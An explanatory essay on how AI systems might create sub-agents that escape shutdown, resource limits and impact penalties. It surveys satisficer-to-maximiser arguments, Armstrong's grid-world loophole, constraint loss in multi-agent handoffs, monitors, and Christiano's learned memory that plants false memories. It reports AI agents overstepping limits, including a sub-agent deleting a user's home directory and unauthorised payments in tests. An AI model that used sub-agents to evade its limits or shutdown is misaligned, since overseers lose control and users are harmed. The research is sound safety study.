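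Tyler's 2009 essay *Stopping Superintelligence* warns that an owner might turn off a machine and then find many helpers and subcontractors still working on its original task. If the machine's goals extend past its switch-off date, it has a reason to set up helpers to pursue them after that date. Limiting its goals to the time before the date removes that reason, but also leaves the machine with no reason to avoid harm that appears later. For example, a machine that valued nothing after 2100 would have no reason to prevent its waste from starting to leak in 2101.

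Tyler still considered the problem fairly tractable. Designers could make the machine treat its helpers as parts of itself, so that switching it off meant switching them off too, and have it tell its subcontractors to stop. It should also suspend its activity for a while before the shutdown, so that inspectors could check whether anything was still going on. These measures depend on the machine keeping track of everything it has built, and on the same limits applying to whatever its helpers build.

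### The person who carries out the plan

Even if the top plan creates an agent, a person usually has to approve the plan. The protection this gives depends on how carefully people check advice from a system that is usually right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell. In another study, recruiters using a high-quality AI read job applications less carefully and made worse decisions than recruiters using a deliberately imperfect one.

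People do not follow every kind of advice so readily. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared conversations with an AI adviser and a human adviser about choices that affect other people. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed participants' behaviour when the choices had real rewards. Perhaps people hold their views about how generous to be more firmly than their views about a shadow on a mammogram. A recommendation to install control software is more like the mammogram case, since the manager who approves it may have no independent opinion of what the software will do.

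A developer can remove the person altogether by connecting the planner to a scaffold, a program that runs whatever code the top-ranked plan contains. The scaffold would execute a plan to create an agent as soon as that plan ranked first. Karnofsky's distinction between displaying a plan and executing it would no longer apply, even though the planner had not changed.

### Agents that settle for enough

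The 2014 argument was related to, but weaker than, one Armstrong published in October 2011 about systems that have goals but pursue them only up to a point. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected score, while a satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold. Satisficers look safer because they can stop, whereas a maximiser that values paperclips always has a reason to make more. In Armstrong's example, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has made 10, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

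*Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that this safety may not last if the satisficer can rewrite itself. The argument starts from an inequality:

E(U | some agent maximises U) ≥ E(U | the same agent satisfices U)

Here U is the utility function and E is the expected value. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U. A satisficer sometimes makes a different decision, so on average it does no better than a maximiser and may do worse. Armstrong allowed an exception when other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers.

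The inequality does not by itself give a satisficer a reason to change, because a satisficer doesn't need the highest score. Armstrong also argued that a satisficer may need a complicated strategy to reach its threshold. If rewriting its own code is simple, it could save effort by becoming a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self. One commenter asked why it would bother to rewrite itself when it could just act as a maximiser would. Another commenter, BruceyB, answered with an example about a game show.

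Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips. The show begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down, she gets 10.

Before the toss, Sally works out what she would do. If she won, she would accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her threshold. Her expected total is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and take the 10, for an expected total of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets her threshold, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

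Sally goes wrong by applying the threshold afresh after the toss. She then no longer counts the 8 paperclips she might have received, so she sees no need for the tenth that would have made up for them. With a threshold of 8.5 she could have stayed a satisficer.

### How the definition changes the answer

Several commenters thought that a real satisficer would place the limit inside the utility function. Suppose each paperclip up to the ninth is worth one unit and any more are worth nothing. Sally then values the 10 paperclips at 9, so she has no reason to rewrite herself as a paperclip maximiser, which would leave her expected utility at 8.5.

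The two definitions also give different results for long shots. One commenter imagined a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips. Its expected yield is 10 paperclips, which satisfies a threshold of 9. But an agent that doesn't value paperclips beyond the ninth would regard the gamble as nearly worthless and rather make 9 paperclips in the ordinary way.

An agent with a bounded utility function already maximises that function. If its utility is capped at 9 and it is 90% sure of having ten paperclips, its expected utility is only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it can still gain by counting them again. A commenter suggested adding a penalty for making too many paperclips. Armstrong replied that such an agent might take over the universe to build better and better ways of checking that there were exactly nine.

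Sally could also commit to a policy before the toss. The policy "if I win, turn down the 9 and take the 10" has an expected value of 9, so it meets her threshold. She can follow it without changing her code, though in this game she then acts just as a maximiser would. Armstrong conceded that such a satisficer might not need to rewrite itself, but thought it might do so as a precaution if it could not work out every policy in advance. Another commenter noted that the satisficer would still differ from a maximiser whenever several policies met the threshold, because it could choose among them by some other rule.

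| What Sally cares about | Expected value as she is | Expected value as a paperclip maximiser | Does she need to rewrite herself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching 9 expected paperclips, judged afresh at each decision | 8.5 | 9 | Yes |
| As many paperclips as possible, but none beyond the ninth count | 8.5 | 8.5 | No |
| Choosing a policy in advance with at least 9 expected paperclips | 9 | 9 | No |

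The game show example therefore shows only that one natural kind of satisficer sometimes has to become a maximiser to reach its target, which is a weaker claim than the post's title suggests.

In a comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Tim Tyler wrote that the discussion had missed the usual danger, which is that a simple and effective way to satisfice often involves building a maximising helper to gather resources. Once the satisficer has what it needs, the helper may carry on unsupervised. Another commenter added that a satisficer might do this if its designers had stopped it from changing its own code, or might build a machine that made paperclips and copies of itself, which would be dangerous without being a maximiser. This version of the argument doesn't depend on Sally's peculiar reasoning about coin tosses, because building the helper only has to be one acceptable way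 of getting the job done.

### Too many acceptable options

By March 2015 Armstrong had come to think that the real problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined, not that they want to become maximisers. A threshold rules out the options that fall below it but doesn't determine which of the others a satisficer will choose.

In Armstrong's example, a satisficer can press a button within the next minute to make one paperclip, which is more than enough to meet its goal. It could just press the button, but it could also turn itself into a maximiser that presses the button as its first step, or send out a sub-agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. It could even write a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction and get readers to suggest creative ways of pressing the button. All of these plans meet the threshold. A satisficer isn't defined as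 preferring to do the minimum necessary, although people imagine that it will, so designers would have to add that preference.

The outcome then depends on the order in which the satisficer considers its options, which the threshold does not determine. If it considers simple physical actions first, it will press the button and stop looking. If it starts with changes to its own code, it may settle on becoming a maximiser before it considers pressing the button.

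There is some reason to think these details will not cancel out. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies decision rules that depend only on the expected utility of each option, and it includes satisficing among the rules that tend to seek power. In the paper's example, the video game *Pac-Man*, few outcomes are possible if Pac-Man dies and many are possible if he stays alive. For most ways of scoring outcomes, such a rule will therefore tend to choose an outcome that requires Pac-Man to stay alive at first. This holds even for an agent that tries to get the lowest score. An agent under one's control would be a way to keep many options open, though keeping options open is not the same as building an agent.

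### Aiming for a range

In *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong described a doubly bounded satisficer, a design that does not become a maximiser, at least not directly. The agent aims to keep the expected value of U between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. Maximising U might push the expected value above r, so the agent generally has a reason not to do it.

Suppose the agent will see two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and must choose one as its score. Its expected score is 2/3 if it always takes the larger number and 1/2 if it picks without looking. If its target for the expected score is a narrow range around 1/2, it can choose at random, and always taking the larger number would overshoot. If the range is around 2/3, it has to take the larger number almost every time, which makes it a maximiser again in practice. The upper bound therefore helps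 only when it is well below the best achievable expected score.

When there is no uncertainty, the design also does not stop the agent from turning itself into a maximiser of a new function that equals 1 when U is within the range and 0 otherwise. And because the range restricts only U, a plan that kept the number of paperclips within bounds while a helper maximised something else would still be acceptable. Armstrong did not think the design was directly useful and offered it as an example of how oddly such agents can behave.

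*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) turns a similar idea into a working planner. The user gives the planner a set of acceptable expected results, called an aspiration, which can cover several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The planner first works out which expected results are achievable from each situation. At every step it chooses an action, possibly at random with calculated probabilities, and sets a new aspiration for each situation that could follow, so that the overall average stays within the original set.

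Many sequences of actions will usually satisfy the user. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to apply safety criteria that favour more conservative behaviour, the sort of deliberate addition Armstrong had said a satisficer needs. Their guarantee covers the quantities the user stated, and it assumes a finite, fully known environment in which no situation recurs. A planner that can only buy fruit cannot create an agent, but if its possible actions include launching another program, the safety criteria have to account for the risks of doing so.

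### Recommending AI without ranking plans

All these systems evaluate plans by their expected effects on the world, whether they then choose the best plan, any plan above a threshold or any plan within a range. Armstrong's arguments apply to systems that do this, and give no reason to expect a system that only describes consequences or predicts text to produce an agent.

A language model might still recommend an agent for other reasons. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models for their five best suggestions on what to study, what career to follow, what to invest in or what kind of company to start. The prompts did not mention AI, but 75% of the lists included it, usually in first place. That could be good advice, but in a separate test the models overestimated the salary advantage of AI jobs. Replacing an ordinary job title with a matching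 AI-related one, with every other detail unchanged, raised their salary estimates by about 10%, while real salaries in the AI jobs were less than 3% higher.

The same may be true when models decide who should do a task. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight models from 2024. In each trial, a model saw ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet on which would do better next. The human was the stronger predictor in half of the trials, so a model that judged well would have bet on each about equally often. When the predictions were about students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. Yet when asked directly how much it trusted each, every model gave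 the human expert a higher average rating.

Neither experiment tested whether a model would include building an agent in a plan. If models carry the same bias into their plans, they could recommend an agent for work that a person would do better. Someone could discover this mistake by comparing the agent's results with a person's. That comparison would not help in Armstrong's case, because the agent would get the best score.

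## Whether sub-agents keep the goals and limits of the system that made them

Suppose a hospital allows its planning system ten hours of computing time to work out next month's staff rota. The system spends one hour writing a second program and starts it on a rented server. The second program then works on the rota for three weeks, but the planning system has still kept to its ten-hour limit.

Armstrong described this difficulty in 2015, in *The subagent problem is really hard*. If a limit on computing time or energy applies to only one system, that system can comply by creating a sub-agent without the limit, as long as it stays within its own limit while doing so. Just as a satisficer can meet its threshold by building a maximiser, an AI confined to a sealed computer could stay inside while arranging for somebody to run an unconfined copy.

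Shutdown has the same gap. Armstrong thought it was easy to install an off switch and possible to make an AI willing to let people press it. But the AI's helpers may carry on without it, as Tyler had warned in 2009, and even an AI with a reason to switch itself off may have no reason to switch off its helpers. Armstrong was writing about AIs with goals, but the argument also applies to a planner that only ranks plans, because a rule that counts only the planner's own resources would allow a plan to start an unlimited sub-agent.

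### What counts as a sub-agent

Designers who want to forbid the creation of sub-agents would first have to define what counts as one. Suppose an AI registers a company and hires a manager to run it. The manager already had goals of her own, and the AI gave her only a salary and some instructions. A rule that counts her as a sub-agent would stop the AI from hiring anyone, but a rule that doesn't would let the AI do through its staff whatever it may not do itself. Armstrong's other hard cases include a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate, none of which needs to do any planning by itself, and a pile of rocks with water running through it that might be an artwork or a slow computer.

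The best definition Armstrong had found was that sub-agents are intelligences that plan and react. A meteor heading for Earth should have a large effect on the future, but if somebody has left a capable sub-agent on Earth, it will probably deflect the meteor, and the effect will be small. An observer could therefore look for large disturbances that have little effect, much as an experimenter blocks a mouse's path to see whether it finds another.

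Armstrong saw two ways this definition could fail. A system that knew the definition could program its sub-agents not to react as it describes. Something else in the environment could also produce the signs of a sub-agent when the system had not built one. For example, an alien on an asteroid might reorganise the solar system only if it detected no sub-agent on Earth.

Armstrong thought designers couldn't restrict sub-agents directly without defining them, but could try to limit how much the AI changes the world, whether through its own actions or through something it built. Such a limit would allow harmless sub-agents. He thought the most promising approach was to have the AI avoid leaving any trace that people could detect later, since a surviving sub-agent would presumably be a trace. He also warned that leftover sub-agents would be bad if the definition of influence had gaps.

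Some readers of the post looked for simpler rules. One suggested that an AI should ask permission before doing anything new, and another thought it would be easier to ban the creation of other superintelligences than to ban every sub-agent. A permission rule helps if the person giving permission understands what the new thing will do and the AI counts setting up a company as something new.

### A penalty on the maker's own power

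Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a way to measure influence. They were worried about agents that make large and perhaps irreversible changes because somebody specified their reward badly. Their method penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

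Here s is the current situation, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect on test goal i if it took the action, or did nothing, and then pursued goal i as well as it could. The sum runs over all the test goals. Picking up the key to a bank vault would raise the expected reward for many goals, so the method penalizes the agent for taking the key even if it never opens the vault. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method led agents to act conservatively and keep options open in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by simple rules.

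Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (February 2020) describes a loophole. A robot in a grid world earns a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. A red button stands for power, and the robot is penalized if it becomes able to reach that button in fewer than the eight turns it would need at the start. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a winding 28-turn corridor instead.

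The robot can build another robot from parts lying nearby. The new robot can take the short route and reach the blue button in nine turns, while its maker stays at the starting point and incurs no penalty. Building is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns. Suppose a reward loses 5% of its value with every turn of delay and building takes five turns. The maker's reward is then worth 0.49 if it builds the second robot and 0.24 if it walks instead.

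The penalty depends on how soon the maker could reach the red button, and the maker is still eight turns away even when the new robot is standing beside the button. Designers might want to add the new robot's power to the calculation, but then they would have to identify it as a sub-agent and work out what else it could have done. Armstrong pointed out that it might have no brain and only roll straight ahead, or might even be a boulder. A boulder can't make decisions, so it makes no sense to ask what it would have done if it had decided differently.

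The trick works only if the maker gives up full control of the sub-agent. If the sub-agent would obey a shout of "go south!", the maker could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would count that. The sub-agent also has to stay off the red button. If it were going to step on the button anyway, the maker could collect the button's reward just by waiting, which would raise the penalty. So the sub-agent can gain the power that the penalty was meant to prevent, as long as it doesn't use that power in the way the penalty measures.

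Armstrong concluded that a sub-agent can make an agent stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. He also thought that building a sub-agent was just the clearest example of a more general trick. An agent can easily avoid a penalty on what it could do later by restricting its own later actions. In the grid world, a robot that locked its joints so that it couldn't turn while walking could go straight past the red button without a sub-agent.

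In a comment on Armstrong's earlier post, *Appendix*, Turner called the loophole the main open challenge in measuring impact, but thought it came from a design choice that somebody could change. Another commenter argued that a good measure would have to assign responsibility, as people do when a couple's child breaks a vase. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility "a red herring" and saying that simple measures already worked in complex environments. Turner proposed penalising an agent for becoming better able to achieve its main goal, since it can't hide that gain without giving it up. Armstrong answered that an agent could still build a sub-agent and then do nothing for ever, because the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

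The grid world is a theoretical counterexample. Armstrong wrote in *In theory* that his argument would be most open to attack where he claimed that an agent could build a sub-agent without triggering the penalty in the process. He had shown this for some situations. For the rest, he relied on the lack of any proof that it was impossible and on a superintelligent agent being clever enough to find a way.

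### Handing down the limits

Arbital's list of ways to prevent unwanted optimisers includes a different remedy, which is that an AI should create only sub-agents that share all its goals and safety properties. A button that stops the AI must also stop its sub-agents. If the AI has a low impact and works only on the current task, its sub-agents must do the same. The AI and its sub-agents together must also not optimise too hard. Otherwise, an AI with a budget of £1,000 could create ten sub-agents, each with the same budget, and together they could spend £11,000.

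An agent is called corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) requires that a corrigible agent build no sub-agents that people can't shut down, and that any successor it builds also shut down on command. The paper argues that its design meets these requirements under certain conditions. For sub-agents that work on part of the task, it relies on the agent having an incentive to avoid building ones that people can't stop. The paper also notes that an agent that meets every requirement may still do some lobbying.

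In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives and ranks them. Deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and having a low impact all come before the task. For agents that act over many steps and create other agents, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation, even when the agent has learned its objectives slightly wrong. The low-impact objective extends Turner and colleagues' penalty, so it matters whether the extended penalty would count the power of the robot in Armstrong's grid world.

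Like Tyler's measures, these proposals depend on the maker recognising what it has made. Nobody can fit a shutdown button to the manager of the AI's company. Defining a sub-agent is less of a problem in systems built on language models, because developers write a specific command for creating sub-agents and can log every use of it.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To make it act, a developer writes a program called a scaffold, which gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as web search. If the model replies with a search request in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a step limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously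 using tools in a loop" in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025).

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) start from Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, which is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. They add that an agent must also represent how actions lead to outcomes. They think a language model alone has only correlations between prompts and responses, but that a system of language models, tools and people can have more agency than any of its parts. Their position paper proposes mechanisms by which this could happen but reports no experiment of its own.

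In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) incidentally tested whether models in a loop adapt. They asked models for facts, such as when books were published, and let them search the web. About 13% of attempts to open a page failed because the site refused access. The models still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly. Some of those answers may have come from memory, but a program that could only follow one fixed route would have failed far more often.

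The same kind of loop can create sub-agents. In *Building an internal agent*, a software developer describes adding a tool that takes a sub-agent's name, a written prompt and a list of files. When the main model calls the tool, the scaffold starts another model with its own instructions and context (the text a model can take into account at one time). The main model chooses which files the sub-agent may see. For a long time the developer kept finding simpler ways to do the same work, but he later rewrote the scaffold so that every agent was in effect a sub-agent.

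*Partial Routing* (2026) uses a similar arrangement. The lead model writes a brief with the objective, the relevant files, the constraints and the standard the work must meet. A worker starts with a fresh context and the lead's tools, and returns a report when it finishes or runs out of steps. Its only information about the user's wishes comes from the brief and the files it shares with the lead.

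### Two systems that create sub-agents

In Anthropic's research system, a lead model reads the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan so that it isn't lost when the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (word fragments). The lead then creates sub-agents that search different parts of the subject at the same time. They return their findings, and the lead decides whether to create more sub-agents. When it has enough information, another agent matches the claims to their sources.

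A team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed. Much of the team's advantage probably came from doing more work. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

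Early versions sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple question. The developers then added rules to the lead's instructions, such as using one agent for a simple fact and two to four for a direct comparison. The lead also wrote briefs that were too vague. When it asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The lead couldn't correct them as they worked because it had to wait for the whole group to finish.

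Anthropic's developers steered delegation mainly by rewriting instructions. *Kimi K2.5*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of a model it released in early 2026, describes training a lead model to delegate. The model can run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls for one task, and finishes up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Nobody defines the sub-agents in advance. Reinforcement learning changed the lead but left the sub-agents' parameters fixed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that creating a sub-agent is one of the actions available to the lead. It also cites the company's figures of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6.

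The lead's reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (sub-tasks finished) + (quality of the result)

Moonshot AI included the λ₁ term because a lead agent in training often reverts to doing everything itself. But a reward for creating sub-agents can teach the lead to create many of them without dividing the work sensibly, which the company calls "spurious parallelism". The λ₂ term discourages this by rewarding finished sub-tasks. Both terms shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

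The company also measured the length of each stage by adding the lead's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the lead takes 2 steps and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 32 steps. Adding a fourth sub-agent shortens the stage only if it takes over some of the 30-step sub-agent's work.

The Kimi lead decides when to create a sub-agent and what to tell it, so it comes closer to creating sub-agents unasked than a system with fixed roles does. However, its developers supplied the command for creating sub-agents and rewarded its use. In both products, people intended the sub-agents to exist, and the lead wrote their goals in words that anyone with the logs can read. These products show that people can make an agent from a text predictor, although developers usually train such models further with rewards. They do not show that an agent would arise in a system that nobody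 had equipped to create one.

They do provide a way to measure how well a goal survives when one system hands it to another.

### How tasks change on the way

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it goal drift when a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall task. In a team, an agent whose role is to find evidence might keep searching after the team has enough to answer, which would be reasonable for its role but would waste the team's effort.

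Goals can also change before a sub-agent starts work. Stojanovska and colleagues tested a single agent that could search the web against a lead agent that had to pass each question to a fresh copy of the same model. For facts from before the models' training data ended, both arrangements were right 77% of the time on average. For newer facts, the single agent was right 75% of the time, and the lead and its copy 66%. Results varied between models, and the smallest, Qwen, often did better with delegation.

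One cause was that leads guessed details they didn't know. When GPT-5 was asked when the 2026 book *The Night We Met* came out, it told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015. A lead told another sub-agent to look for a film called *The Calamity Club*. The 2026 novel of that name appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but it guessed 1913, and the lead accepted the answer. When GPT-5 had to delegate and described what kind of work a title was, it was right for 93% of the older books and 6% of the new ones.

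Stojanovska and colleagues also limited searches in a way that shows Armstrong's problem in a harmless form. For a list of five books, the single agent could make ten searches. The lead could make ten requests to sub-agents, each with a fresh allowance of two searches, so the team could make twenty. The researchers chose these limits deliberately, but someone who meant to cap the total at ten would have got twice that many.

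Agents may also delegate a task without passing on what the recipient needs to do it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tested agents with different roles in a company's workflow, found that this happened often. Some agents delegated too early, for example by asking for a check of a code branch that did not exist yet.

Delegation clearly helps with tasks that involve a lot of reading. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), six models worked on five document-review tasks and were told either to use sub-agents or to work alone. Across 1,200 runs, requiring sub-agents raised the average share of files opened by at least one agent from 86.9% to 97.3%. A sub-agent with a fresh context can focus entirely on a few files, and an instruction to read them is harder to misunderstand.

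### How limits get lost

A sub-agent's brief can describe the task accurately but omit what the user didn't want done. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift. A limit may still appear in the prompt or the final summary but no longer govern the action that matters.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, show how a requirement can come to be treated as optional when one agent passes work to another. In one example, a company wants to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the security team hasn't approved it. A reviewing agent notices the missing approval. The resulting note describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold anything up, and the next agent, which sees only the note, sends the summary, even though the missing approval is mentioned at every stage.

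The researchers generated notes under several conditions and checked whether each note still required approval for the action. When the note put off responsibility for the problem, 76.7% of notes lost the requirement, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. After repeated summarising, 97.2% lost it, but only 31.9% led to the forbidden action. When the note included the original requirement unchanged, no agent took the forbidden action. The researchers chose conditions that would stress-test the notes, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

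Sun and colleagues then took a set of damaged notes and restored the full requirement, including who could give approval and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorisation, without repairing the note, reduced them to 1.6%. An agent can therefore behave well after a bad handoff, so someone who looks only at its final action won't notice the problem.

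A sub-agent that exceeds the limits of its task can do serious damage. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and said the agent had been running with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

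Xu and colleagues built 600 ordinary office tasks to measure this kind of failure. In one, the agents have to check a batch of supplier payments and prepare it for approval, but must not pay anyone, though they have a tool for doing so. The tasks include no attempts to trick the agents, so any pressure to overstep comes from the usual tendency to finish a job.

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
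|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% |
| Agents that pass work between equals | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% |
| Three levels of supervisors | 19.8% |

These figures are averages over five models. Teams with supervisors also completed more of the tasks, 97.1% compared with about 86% for the other arrangements. Extra levels did not make the limit more likely to disappear, since more than 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff however many levels there were. In the taller hierarchies, more of those losses led to an unauthorised action. Taller hierarchies also had more workers and more tool calls, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from height alone.

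A cautious worker agent can hide a lead agent's failure to pass on a limit. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled both roles, the lead's instructions left out the limit in 44.7% of tasks, but supervised teams took an unauthorised action in only 1.0%. That rate rose to 24.9% when Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work. All-Nano teams averaged about 9%, so the mixed team did worse than teams using either model alone. A developer who had tested only Sol would have had no warning of this, and many developers will want to save money by pairing a strong lead with cheap workers.

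Xu and colleagues tried two ways to keep limits in force. In one, an agent that hands off a task also passes on a written policy, which may be narrower than the one it received but not wider. This is close to Arbital's proposal that sub-agents should inherit their maker's safety properties. This method eliminated unauthorised actions, but the agents narrowed the policy too much because they couldn't predict what the workers would need. The policy blocked up to 54.5% of necessary actions and cut the share of completed tasks by as much as 36.3 percentage points.

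The other method uses a separate agent to write a policy from the user's original request. The policy stays outside the team, and a monitor compares every action with it before the action takes effect. This reduced unauthorised actions for every model and lowered the overall task completion rate by only 1.6 points. It did not stop all unauthorised actions, partly because the tests automatically approved any action that the monitor referred to the user. The monitor checks each action no matter which agent requests it, so it doesn't need to distinguish sub-agents from other agents. It would miss a program that a sub-agent had started on a rented server, unless it had flagged the launch as unauthorised.

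## Parts that manage memory, computation and search

A sub-agent might also form without a command to create one, among the parts that manage a system's own work. Suppose a system advises a lawyer during a six-month trial. It can't store everything in detail, so some part of it has to choose what to keep. A receipt mentioned in week two may not matter until week twenty, so to choose well, that part has to anticipate what the lawyer will ask.

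Engineers can write rules by hand for what an AI agent should select, keep and consolidate in memory, but *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) notes that agents increasingly learn this from their own interactions.

### How a memory could acquire a goal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in Arbital's *Optimization and goals* that a learned memory could make a system goal-directed even if its designers had tried to rule out planning. His example is a robot controller. The designers want it to take whichever action its user would most approve of at that moment, without considering later effects. It consists of two functions:

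a_t = A(s_t)

s_{t+1} = S(s_t, x_t)

Here s_t is the controller's memory at step t, a fixed-length list of numbers. The observation from the robot's sensors is x_t, and the action is a_t. A computes the action from the memory, and S computes the next memory from the current memory and the new observation. People record the robot's observations and write tables of how much they would approve of each possible action at each step. Training adjusts A and S to maximize total approval over the whole recording.

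A cannot plan, because it only labels each memory with the action likely to win the most approval. Christiano's argument is about S:

1. The memory is too small to hold everything in detail, and A has too little time for long calculations. S therefore has to keep some facts, drop others, and carry out long calculations over many steps.
2. Training counts the approval at every later step. A memory designed only for the next action would lose everything that wasn't immediately relevant, so training favours memories that stay useful.
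3. Which memories will be useful depends on what happens later, so a good S has to make predictions. For example, it need not store a fact that somebody is about to repeat.
4. Simple rules could do some of this. With enough training data, and a wide enough range of possible functions, they should converge on choosing whichever memory leads to the most approval in the long run.

By the fourth step, S selects its outputs for their consequences, so it is goal-directed, even though it outputs only memories. During training, S could not affect events, because the same recorded observations followed whatever it stored. Once the controller runs a real robot, what S stores affects what the robot does and therefore what happens next. Christiano expects a good general learner to pick up this pattern along with many others.

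The first effects might be harmless. S can save space by forgetting where an item is, because somebody will probably remind the controller if it can't find the item when asked. But S could also store a false memory that the user asked the robot to write down an address. Suppose that writing it down without being asked loses 2 units of approval, and that having it on paper gains half a unit on each of ten later occasions. The false memory then raises total approval by 3 units. A still chooses the action that best fits the memory it receives, so the robot writes down the address.

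In Christiano's most extreme case, which he calls facetious, S stores a false memory that the user asked for another AI whose goal is to maximise the controller's future approval. The robot would then build this sub-agent even though the part that chooses its actions never looks ahead.

### Doubts about the memory argument

The controller had some long-term aims from the start because, although nobody wanted A to plan, the designers trained S on total approval over the whole recording. Christiano considered training S only on how useful its memory was at the next step, and hoping that the resulting habits would also work over longer periods, but he thought this too optimistic. People could instead approve or reject each change to the memory, but engineers would then have to work out how the system should store its knowledge.

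How S would behave after moving from recordings to a real robot is also uncertain, because training never rewarded it for influencing events. If S had only learned many habits, such as storing names and dropping remarks about the weather, it would probably go on applying them. To start storing false memories, it would have to calculate consequences and revise the calculation as it learned. Christiano expects sufficiently strong training to produce this behaviour but does not prove that it would. He thinks a weak enough S would have no goals, and he doesn't know whether goal-directed behaviour would appear before or after human-level performance.

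A memory that learns from its own interactions has less of this protection. What it stores changes what happens next during training, so training could directly reward storing a false memory that is useful. The systems in the survey are already agents, but developers could train the memory of a question-answering system in the same way.

### Searches that manage themselves

Networks can also learn how long to compute. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes "adaptive computation", in which a network repeats its calculation more often on the hard parts of a problem. If designers trained it only to reduce errors, it would repeat the calculation as often as possible on every part, so they penalize each repetition. Gwern also reports that Jeff Dean of Google suggested using machine learning wherever computers rely on rules of thumb, such as when choosing which data to keep in fast memory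 and which job to interrupt.

These examples support the early steps of Christiano's argument, since managing resources is a real problem and learned methods are often good at it. But the parts that manage resources usually have few options. For example, a network that decides whether to repeat a calculation can only repeat it or stop.

Bostrom worried about a search with many more options. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes passages from his book *Superintelligence* in which a programmer specifies what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution. Sophisticated software might start by planning its search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computers. It would judge these plans by a criterion such as the probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. Acquiring more computers or getting rid of people who might interrupt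 would raise that probability. Bostrom thought that if the software found and carried out such a plan, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

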